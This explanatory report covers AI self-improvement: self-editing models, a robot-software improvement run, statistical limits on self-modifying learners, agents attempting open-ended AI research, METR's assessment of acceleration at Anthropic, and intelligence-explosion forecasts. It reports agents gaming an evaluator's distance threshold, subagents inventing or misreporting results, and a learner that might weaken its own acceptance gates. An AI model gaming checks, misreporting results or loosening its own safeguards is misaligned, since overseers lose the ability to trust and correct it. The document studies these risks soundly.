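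The 27-billion-weight model found the fault by comparing the largest weight in each matrix with the median. In the damaged matrix, the largest was 1,397 times the median, while in the others it was at most about 162 times. The model capped the extreme weights in this matrix and 19 others, which raised the copy's accuracy from zero to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. When the researchers capped only the damaged matrix, accuracy reached 55.0%, so the model's unnecessary changes to the other 19 had lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points.

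All three smaller models left their copies at zero. The 9-billion-weight model printed a measure of how much the weights in each matrix varied. The figure for the damaged matrix was about eight times as large as any other, but the model did not act on it.

These repair sessions are better evidence that size matters than the sessions on undamaged models. When undamaged, the smaller models were tested only under the 16,384-token limit, and the largest model also finished without an edit in its session under that limit. But each model had only one repair session, and all four models came from the same family.

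### Changing the training data or the agent's code

SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues introduced in 2025, also changes a model's weights, but through training. The model writes its own training data and chooses settings for the training run, then gradient descent updates the weights. Fan and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning first teaches the model to write useful data. SEAL therefore goes a step beyond training on selected outputs, because the model also learns what data to write.

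The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in 2025, rewrites the code of a programming agent. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is useful. The Darwin version keeps an archive of modified agents and selects among them by testing rather than proof. This process has improved its benchmark scores. Testing makes the method practical, but a good score is weaker evidence than a proof because the agent may have adapted to that benchmark.

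| System | What can change | What judges a change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 27-billion-weight Qwen model | Its weights, through direct edits | Comparisons with the original model | The network's design and the testing software |
| SEAL | Its weights, through training data and settings that it writes | How useful the data are for training | The use of gradient descent to update weights |
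| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Benchmark results | The language model's weights |

All three systems work on tasks whose results software can score. A kitchen robot's performance is harder to judge, and its failures are harder to explain.

### A robot that improved without finishing its task

In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, Wang (2026) let coding agents improve the software of a robot in a simulated kitchen. The main task was to move mustard and mayonnaise from a counter to the top shelf of a fridge, which took about 15 steps. After each round of attempts, the agents examined the failures. They could rewrite the robot's programs and skills or install outside models, such as one that recognizes objects. Humans could repair the tests and other supporting software, but not the robot's skills.

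The run lasted 123 rounds over several weeks. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and later GPT-6 Astra, and 57 of their changes passed every test. Yet the robot failed all 486 attempts at the fridge task and all 256 attempts at a simpler one, moving an item to a cabinet. It succeeded in 14 of 230 attempts to move an item to the sink, but in nine of those 14 successes it had failed at an intermediate step, and sometimes the object fell into the sink.

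The agents did make one clear discovery, which was that the robot should look around when it could not see its target. The condiments started outside the robot's view, but the evaluator at first reported a different cause of failure, so the agents kept changing how the robot chose among the objects it could see. Humans then corrected the evaluator to report that the target was not visible. The agents requested a model for choosing new viewpoints, found a bug in the planner they received, and built a skill for looking around, which the robot was using by round 16.

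Wang concludes that self-improvement depends on three conditions. The agent must receive a correct description of the failure, it must be able to fix the failure by changing only what it is allowed to change, and the tests must show whether one version is better than another. The search skill met all three conditions once the humans had corrected the evaluator.

Wrong descriptions caused other problems too. The evaluator counted a target as reachable if it was within 0.85 meters of the base of the robot's arm. The agents learned to park the robot almost exactly at that distance, where the arm often could not grasp the target. The software also recorded 88 requests for new models as failed code changes. The agents later declined to work on one problem 15 times, citing a request that the software had lost.

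The task of finding the top shelf did not meet the condition that the system be able to express a fix. The robot's vision models could find shelves but could not tell which was on top. The agents tried to make up for this by adding geometric rules, until the skill had 3,056 lines of code and 33 adjustable thresholds. They tried 27 times to fix a failure that the software had recorded in two scenes, but every attempt worked in one scene and failed in the other.

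A vision-language model with 7 billion weights found the top shelf in all four recorded views that Wang tried. The agents' own models could probably have found it too, but the agents could pass its location to the robot only by writing code. They switched to a vision-language model only after a human suggested it, and the models they installed never ran on the robot because none of its skills called them.

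The tests often could not show whether a change had helped. The software repeated 36 comparisons in which the old and new versions of a skill had given different results, and in 16 of them the difference did not recur. Changes to later steps were especially hard to test because few attempts reached those steps.

In the second half of the run, only 2.7% of fridge attempts got through the first four steps. An edit that raised the success rate of the fifth step from 30% to 60% would therefore raise the chance of finishing by only 0.8 percentage points, even if every later step always worked. In 100 tests from the start of the task, only about three would reach the edited step.

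Most of the learning therefore took place in perception, the first stage of every task, which accounted for 51 of the 57 accepted changes. In round 118, the agents found a way to grasp objects that won repeated comparisons in new scenes, but the next 60 attempts at the three tasks all failed.

Wang argues that the coding agents were rarely the bottleneck. The search skill supports this, since the agents solved it once they had the right information. But this was a single run in one kitchen, with no comparison run, and both the agents' models and the testing software changed during it. Wang acknowledges that a different agent or more computing power might have solved the task. The run also gives direct evidence only that the system could learn some parts of the fridge task, not that it could ever have completed it.

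Other robot projects have done better. Wang cites ENPIRE, in which coding agents reached nearly perfect success on tasks requiring fine control of real robots. Its developers built automatic resetting and checking into the system, which fits Wang's view that reliable tests matter.

### When useful edits undermine learning

An edit can improve a system's test score while making the right rule harder to learn. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) illustrates this with a learner that labels each number between −1 and 1 "yes" if a polynomial is positive at that number, and "no" otherwise. The learner can switch to another training method, which changes how it searches for a rule but not which rules it can represent. It can also raise the degree of its polynomial by one, which lets it represent more rules.

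Suppose the correct answer is yes for positive numbers and no for negative ones, and the learner has ten examples at −0.9, −0.7 and so on up to 0.9. The label on 0.9 is wrong. A polynomial of degree one can change sign only once, so it gets at most nine examples right. A polynomial of degree two can change sign twice and get all ten right, so raising the degree looks useful. But the learner then wrongly answers no to every number above some point between 0.7 and 0.9. If new cases are spread evenly from −1 to 1, these mistakes add 5 to 15 percentage points of error.

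With degree nine, the learner can fit any labels on ten different numbers, much as the curve at the start of the report fit ten measurements.

The theorem generalizes this example. Wang and colleagues consider the family of all rules that the learner could reach through edits it would accept. They use the classical link between VC dimension and learnability to prove that the learner keeps a guarantee for every distribution of data if and only if this family has a finite VC dimension. Polynomials of degree d have a VC dimension of d + 1, so the guarantee holds if the degree is capped but not if it can grow without limit.

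Limiting each version of the learner separately does not guarantee effective learning. A family containing one rule has a VC dimension of 0, but a learner that can move between such families without limit may be able to reach every possible rule.

The theorem still allows a learner with unlimited reach to succeed. A learner that penalizes high degrees, for example, can learn any particular polynomial rule, but the number of examples it needs depends on the rule, and there is no longer a single number that is enough for all of them.

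To prove that self-editing can push a learner past this limit, Wang and colleagues also assume that the learner can always find an edit that adds capacity without worsening its fit, and that it values extra capacity for its own sake. Real systems may do neither. But the researchers point out that a learner can cross the limit even if it doesn't value capacity, as long as nothing stops it from accepting edits that add more.

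### The two-gate rule

Wang and colleagues propose a rule for accepting edits safely. The first gate requires a clear improvement on validation data, which are examples kept separate from training:

new validation error ≤ old validation error − (2ε + τ)

Here ε is the most the validation error can differ from the true error, and τ is the smallest true improvement worth accepting. The second gate requires the new version to stay within a family of rules whose VC dimension is at most K. The designer fixes this family before looking at the validation data, and K can be larger when there are more training examples.

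Suppose ε is 3 percentage points, τ is 1 point, and the old version has a validation error of 20%. The new version must then score 13% or less. The old version's true error is at least 17%, and the new version's is at most 16%, so the edit must have reduced the true error by at least 1 point. This requirement also limits the number of edits. If the learner starts with a true error of 20% and the best rule in the family has a true error of 5%, it can accept at most 15 edits.

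Without the second gate, the learner might try so many rules that one scored well on the validation data by luck. The limit ε has to hold for every rule in the family at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. For n validation examples, it is proportional to

√((K + ln(1/δ)) / n)

The limit covers the whole family, so the learner can reuse the same validation data for many edits, but a larger family needs more data. If the constant of proportionality is 1, K is 10 and δ is 5%, keeping ε at 3 points takes about 14,400 examples. For a network with billions of weights, K would be so large that the rule would reject almost every edit, including good ones.

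Like the three-way split of error, the guarantee assumes independent examples from one unchanging source, so it does not cover a robot whose software affects what it sees next. It also assumes that the learner finds the rule with the lowest training error in its current family. The analysis ignores computing time, and it considers one kind of edit at a time unless someone can limit the combined capacity of all the changes. For an agent that writes code, a useful limit on that combined capacity may be hard to calculate.

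The theorem still helps distinguish weight edits from code edits. The Qwen model could change the values of its weights but not their arrangement, so it was limited to the family of rules its network could already represent. An agent that keeps adding code can move beyond the family it started with. The robot's shelf-finding skill resembled the growing polynomial because the agents kept adding rules that fixed one recorded scene but did not work in the other.

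The two gates also need protection from the learner, which may weaken them to let more edits through if it can change them. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping the gates fixed, enforcing them from outside the learner, or requiring every change to them to preserve the limit on capacity. They do not fully solve the problem of how to protect whatever protects the gates.

Fixed gates can also be wrong. In the robotics run, only humans could change the tests and supporting software, and they made 113 repairs, about two for each robot change the system accepted. Wang therefore recommends letting agents propose changes to the tests, then replaying old decisions to see which would change. Someone would still have to judge whether the new decisions were better.

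## AI agents doing AI research

The coding agents in the kitchen experiment could count the robot's failures, but research often has no such score. Someone has to decide which question is worth asking, whether a failed experiment refutes an idea, and when the results are good enough to publish. The learner here is the whole research organization, including its people, agents, experiments and the models they produce.

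Two investigations from 2026 seem to conflict on how well AI agents do AI research. Agents working alone failed at two open-ended research projects. But Anthropic, whose staff use agents heavily, appears to be improving its models about twice as fast as before.

### Two questions without published answers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions from two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers or remember them from training. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a table of new data differs from the data a prediction model was built for.

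Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, with $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, a separate budget for experiments on rented processors, and full web access. It had five days, which the researchers later extended to six. It could also start subagents, including one that reviewed its drafts and saw only the paper and the conference's review form. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers on the conference's scale of 1 to 6. They gave the persona paper a 2 ("reject") and the table-data paper a 1 ("strong reject").

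The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem themselves, including repeated crashes on four rented machines caused by a missing system folder. During the runs, the researchers only had to fix a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

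The agents also started with sensible ideas. The original authors said that these resembled their own early approaches.

### Giving up on ideas too early

The problems began when the first experiments gave disappointing results. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The table-data agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It then decided to write a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could work, and never resumed its search for one.

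The agents tested their ideas on small datasets that they picked by hand or generated. Small tests can make a good idea look useless. Suppose a new method raises accuracy from 70% to 75%. With 50 test cases for each method, the new one will score no better than the old one in about a third of comparisons, but with 2,000 cases each, this will almost never happen. An agent that drops an idea after one small test will discard many good ones. These agents tried their most ambitious ideas first, so the ones they were left with were the least interesting.

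The agents could have afforded larger tests. The persona agent spent just over a third of its $3,000, and the table-data agent left about $1,770 unspent. One agent declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Both agents could check their remaining time and money at any time. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the agents had a poor sense of how much they could do in an hour because they learned from text written by people, who work much more slowly.

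### Fifteen reviews without an acceptance

The reviewing subagent never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision. Many of its criticisms were right. For example, it objected that the persona agent had picked the character traits in its experiments by hand, and the human expert later made the same objection. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They could have started a subagent with a clean context and tried a new approach, but neither agent restarted its project.

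Part of the problem was that the reviews listed serious flaws alongside many small ones, and the agents treated them as about equally important. The agents also put too much weight on the most lenient of three outside AI reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

If AI reviewers can recognize good research more reliably than agents can produce it, developers could use the reviews for reinforcement learning. This would be another case of the generation–verification gap. But the subagent's reviews do not show that this gap exists, because it reviewed only bad papers, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. The subagent was also too generous, usually giving a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright.

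The experts criticized the choice of data, the lack of new ideas and the dense writing, and found that the conclusions went beyond the evidence. Viet Nguyen, who graded the table-data paper, called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that no signal could work. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

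However, the agents did not cheat, and they gave up attractive claims that their experiments contradicted. The researchers found five cases in which subagents had invented or misreported results, and the main agents had caught all five before the final draft.

After early trial runs, the researchers also asked a newer model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the agents' software using records of what had gone wrong. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none seemed to fix the main problems. Anthropic limits Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, so this result may understate what the model could do without those limits.

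### How strong is the evidence from two papers?

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and they had spent months answering the same questions in their own way. Some of the project's lead researchers were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, as they acknowledge. The OpenClaw bug forced 14 restarts in one run and five in the other, and the agent lost some of its context each time.

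To check whether OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 had caused the problems, the researchers repeated the table-data project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software. This agent did better at finding a real dataset of the right kind, but it again ran tests that were too small and contributed nothing new. It also misjudged its budget in the opposite direction, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

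The experiment is stronger evidence that the agents failed than that they could have succeeded. They had good first ideas, did the engineering and received useful criticism, so they had much of what they needed. But none of the changes the researchers tried made an agent succeed. More reasoning improved the literature reviews and the writing but did not fix the main problems. These models may lack the judgment needed to succeed.

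Agents do better at research tasks that a program can score than at open-ended ones. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which agents beat human experts at training small language models efficiently and at using weaker models to train stronger ones. They say they do not know how much of the work at leading AI companies can be scored this way and how much depends on open-ended questions. If most of it can be scored, agents could speed up AI development a great deal without being able to write a good conference paper.

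### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), a study of what happens when agents and people work together. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

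The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before.

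| Measure | Current rate divided by earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 |
| Anthropic's index, including unreleased models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| Anthropic's index, with other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

The confidence interval allows for random variation in the scores but not for every choice METR made in analyzing them. With the least favorable choices, the estimate is 1.1, which is close to no acceleration. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

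Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes two further weaknesses. The index uses tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the overall improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The first weakness is especially important given the two-paper experiment, because such an index would not measure the ability to choose a research direction.

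### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not why Anthropic's models improved faster. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate of progress has doubled, a simple reading is that AI accounts for 0.8 of the added 1.0, so without AI Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate. But nobody can observe Anthropic without AI over the same period, and METR describes the estimate as very uncertain. It also thinks that other causes probably contributed a lot in late 2025.

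Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training models.

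METR found no clear evidence that a shortage of new algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could only say that Anthropic had removed evidence and which conclusions depended on it.

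McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argues that a detailed account of the causes would be commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. This concern is reasonable, but without that account the public has to rely on METR's judgment for the most important claims, including the 80% estimate and the lack of bottlenecks. He said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

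An earlier Anthropic report shows why access to the private evidence matters. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public risk report in August described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version called a factor above 2 plausible, though its central estimate was slightly lower. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR thinks the public report understated the acceleration overall.

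METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than the index shows. In informal polls, those who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

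Some of the difference may be error. In a 2025 METR trial, described in IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* ("Does AI really make coding faster?"), 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but afterward believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggests that newer ones do save programmers time. But the trial is a good reason not to rely on people's impressions of their own speed. In a May review, METR (2026) also criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions.

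The employees could also be right about their own work without the company moving 12 times as fast. Suppose a project takes 12 days of programming and analysis and 10 days of waiting for training runs to finish. If AI makes the programming and analysis 12 times as fast, they take one day, and the whole project takes 11 days instead of 22, which is only twice as fast.

In general, if AI speeds up a share f of the original work by a factor s, then

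overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. In the example, f, the share of the work that AI speeds up, is 12/22, or about 55%. Even if AI made 90% of the work 12 times as fast, the whole project would be only 5.7 times as fast. If the remaining steps include meetings, decisions and long experiments, they soon take up most of the time.

Researchers can start more projects while they wait, but these projects compete for the same computers. METR found that computing power is unlikely to prevent further progress, but a fixed supply of computers can still reduce the benefit of faster programming.

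AI also changes which tasks people choose to do. An engineer might use AI to build a chart of test results in an hour that would have taken two days by hand. If the engineer would not have thought the chart worth making without AI, the benefit to the company is the value of the chart, which may be much less than the two days of work apparently saved.

Counting employees' output instead of asking them also leaves it uncertain how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI did much of the writing, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the true gain. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) calculates from this figure that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output, assuming that the new code is as useful as the old, though some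 of his METR colleagues disagree.

A stricter definition makes such claims easier to compare. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold gain as one where Anthropic would do equally well without AI if its technical staff could do four hours of any activity, including meetings and thinking as well as programming, in one hour. According to the essay, it is very unlikely that Anthropic's models provided a gain that large. Even a fourfold gain in labor might not quadruple progress, because the company would still have the same computers.

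### Why both findings can be true

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents that had to choose their own direction for six days. At Anthropic, by contrast, people choose the questions, notice when an agent is on the wrong track and decide which results to trust. A researcher who sees an agent reject an idea after 50 test cases can tell it in a minute to collect 2,000, and the agent has already shown that it can do the engineering. People can therefore benefit greatly from agents that do poor research when working alone.

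An organization can also learn when its agents do not. Any lesson the agents in the two-paper experiment learned would survive only in their notes or files, but Anthropic's staff can use it to choose better training data, write better tests or change the training method for the next model. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so a useful discovery could reach a new model within months. The knowledge remains with the staff and in the code and data, so each new model can benefit from it without remembering what its predecessor did.

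This explanation fits METR's finding that AI mostly assists people, but nobody has tested it directly. Another possibility is that Anthropic's newest models have better judgment than Opus 4.8 and would do much better on the same two questions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, on a larger set of papers. Another useful test would be to repeat the experiment with a few hours of guidance from the original authors. If that guidance were enough for the agents to produce a good paper, their main weakness would be choosing what to do, not carrying it out.

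## What the gap implies for forecasts of self-improving AI

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. People still choose the research questions and judge the results, and some forecasters expect far faster progress once AI can do both. The basic reasoning dates to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design an even better one. Good predicted that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

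### The argument in four premises

Modern forecasts of a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months or a few years, usually follow this reasoning:

1. AI systems become able to do AI research without people.
2. Their research produces AI systems that learn better than they do.
3. These better learners soon master whatever skills they still lack.
4. Each generation therefore speeds up the next, and progress feeds on itself.

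The first three premises all move from what a system could learn to what it will learn, and the fourth depends on them.

Automating research takes judgment as well as engineering, and the agents that failed at two open-ended projects were much better at engineering than at judgment. The best defense of the premise that AI can automate research is that AI judgment is improving and that large numbers of agents can make up for some of what it lacks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This is only partial evidence, because making one good decision is easier than steering a project for a week. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth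 and Davidson, 2025) argues that soon after AI can automate its own research, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones.

The claim that this research will produce better learners has good support. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* notes that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars needed vastly more practice. Human learning proves that a much more efficient learner can exist, much as compiled weights prove that a network can run an algorithm, but it does not prove that anyone will find one soon. Researchers do have a good record of finding smaller improvements. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

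The claim that better learners will soon master whatever skills they lack is the largest jump from capacity to effective learning. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought defends it in the Transformer article. He reasons that an AI system that could quickly learn to practice law, play Pokémon and predict drug discoveries would probably have found a general way of learning. A small sample of human-made tasks might then be enough to confirm that this method also works in the physical world.

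This is plausible for skills that a system can practice and check. But the transformer that predicted orbits had millions of examples, and its training did little to favor learning about forces. The language models that never solved a problem got no rewards to learn from. A better learner would still need some data and feedback, though less than these systems.

### A model of the feedback loop

Even if AI takes over the research and keeps producing better learners, progress accelerates only if the researchers improve faster than the remaining problems get harder. Cunningham and colleagues start from a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how little computation it needs to reach a given level of performance, and let L be the amount of research labor. Then

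rate of improvement in A is proportional to A^(1−b) · L^m

The number b measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and m measures how much extra labor helps.

Once AI does all the research, L grows with A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. The number m can then exceed 1, since better software may also make each researcher more capable. Replacing L with A gives a rate proportional to A^(1−b+m), so each doubling of A takes 2^(b−m) times as long as the one before. Progress therefore accelerates if m is greater than b and slows if m is less than b.

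The table sets b to 1 and assumes that the first doubling takes three months.

| m | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 26 days | 17 months |
| 1.0 | Equally long | 3 months | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 1.23 times as long | 19 months | 7.6 years |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. This takes less than eight years even when progress is slowing down, so AI could improve enormously without an explosion. With m at 1.2, the doubling times add up to only 23 months however many doublings there are, so A would become infinite within two years. Real software would reach some limit first, so the formula can apply only until then.

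The learning failures described earlier would reduce m. A thousand agents that all drop a good idea after the same small test contribute little more than one such agent. Davidson and Houlden's model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* includes diminishing returns to parallel labor for this kind of reason. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects repetition to grow as companies add more agents and computing power.

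### Delays that AI cannot shorten

The growth formula leaves out time spent waiting, which limits the overall speed-up as Amdahl's law describes. If 20% of a research cycle goes to waiting for real-world results, making the rest 10 times as fast makes the whole cycle only about 3.6 times as fast. However fast the rest becomes, the whole cycle cannot become more than 5 times as fast.

If every doubling of A takes the same number of cycles, this delay turns accelerating progress into steady exponential growth. But steady growth could still be very fast. A doubling time that started at three months could fall to about 18 days before the delay stopped it from falling further.

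Eth and Davidson consider two delays that could prevent an intelligence explosion when the amount of hardware is fixed: the limited number of experiments that can run at once, and the months it takes to train a new model. They think AI could plausibly work around both, because better algorithms also make experiments and training more efficient. If a new method needs a tenth of the computation, a 60-day training run takes six days. Unlike the length of a medical trial, which doesn't change when the software analyzing it improves, training time can therefore shrink, although it may do so too slowly to keep up with the rest of the research.

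Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar limit within software. Suppose training depends on two processes that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's computation to almost nothing, the other uses as much as before, so overall efficiency can at most double. They expect AI to help more with some parts of model training than others, which could produce temporary "growth spurts" instead of lasting acceleration.

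Hardware could limit progress in another way, because some algorithms work well only with a lot of computing power. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues consider a formula in which capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect. They cite evidence that past algorithmic progress has helped mainly at large scales. But this may be because researchers with growing computing power looked for algorithms that could use it. If computing power stopped growing, they might look for different ones.

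### How strong is the loop now?

Past growth gives a way to estimate whether m is greater than b. If software improves at a steady rate, m/b equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. In March 2025, Eth and Davidson concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which would put m/b above 1. They therefore thought that AI able to automate its own development could produce dramatically better AI within months, even without more computers.

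However, they measured research effort by the number of human researchers, who also had more and more computing power for experiments. If that computing power counts as effort too, it accounts for part of the improvement, and the ratio may be lower.

Cunningham and colleagues included computing power in their estimate of September 2026. They assumed that software efficiency and research effort each triple every year, so the ratio is 1. In their model, AI progress sustains its own acceleration if

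(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research) × (effect of software on AI capability) > 1

The return to research is the ratio m/b. The estimated effect of software on capability, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, is about 6.5. The remaining factor must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must make research at least 15% more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

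To estimate the actual effect, the researchers compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9% per point, so the loop has roughly 60% of the strength it needs. The researchers think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would mean the loop is weaker than this estimate, but they also see signs that the loop is getting stronger.

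Using a different published estimate of software progress can reverse this conclusion. One such estimate has software efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the estimated actual effect.

In a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, the futurist Ramez Naam estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His estimate puts the loop at 10% to 20% of the required strength, much lower than Cunningham and colleagues' estimate.

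A self-improvement loop can be too weak to sustain itself and still greatly speed up progress. Suppose a 1% improvement leads to another 0.5%, which leads to another 0.25%, and so on. The total is 2%, twice the original improvement. The doubled pace at Anthropic is therefore compatible with a loop that has only half the strength it would need to sustain itself. A self-sustaining loop would keep accelerating progress even with no growth in human staff or computing power, and nobody has observed AI development under those conditions.

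### Benchmarks and everyday research

Naam's main evidence comes from tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave the company's models. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human intervention 86% of the time. If a project needed 20 such tasks in a row and nobody could correct a failure, it would succeed only about 5% of the time. An agent could do much better if it noticed its mistakes and tried again.

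Over the first seven months of 2026, OpenAI's models could handle tasks of about 15 minutes with 80% reliability, and the July results were similar to the average. Naam compares this with about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, which he extrapolated from benchmark results, though he acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ. Researchers may also intervene when a model is merely slow or when they change their minds, so the 15-minute figure may understate what the models can do alone.

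Lambert thinks agents will keep doing well at narrow goals, such as lowering a model's error on a test set, without becoming equally good at building models that people find useful. He argues that the best researchers make many ideas work together, which requires balancing several measures at once. He also worries that skills gained through reinforcement learning will not carry over to building better models.

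Lambert therefore expects progress to look more like a straight line than an exponential curve. That forecast means different things on different measures of progress. In the growth model with b at 1, A would rise in a straight line only if m were 0, meaning that extra AI researchers contributed nothing. But on the Epoch index, a straight line corresponds to exponential growth in A, because each doubling of efficiency adds about the same number of points. On that scale, his forecast is compatible with m at 1, and even with a loop that keeps software improving rapidly.

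Cunningham and colleagues treat narrow progress as a distinct possibility, in which AI becomes much better at tasks that are easy to check, including some parts of AI research, but improves slowly at work that is harder to check. The feedback loop depends only on the skills that speed up AI research, so that research could accelerate without a comparable change in the wider economy. However, the narrow systems might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples and keeps updating a model's weights after release. Narrow progress could then quickly become broad, as premise 3 requires.

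### The data bottleneck

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues in the Transformer article that missing data would slow an intelligence explosion even if AI learned more efficiently. AI research depends on skills that people learn through experience, such as designing experiments, coordinating many projects and running huge computer clusters. Much of that knowledge is in people's heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has done.

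Companies could collect more data, but that would take time. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera, describing their work aloud and answering an AI system's questions. He thinks this would take months to produce enough data, that the first attempt would fail, and that researchers would then need more time to learn how to use the recordings. Three rounds of six months each would take a year and a half, however fast the software improved. Reed expects such delays to stretch a takeoff over several more years.

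Davidson replies that AI companies have strong reasons to solve the problem and already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data. But money can't always buy the right data quickly. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for AI developers, told Transformer that work on defending models against malicious instructions requires experts in attacking them, and that few people have this skill.

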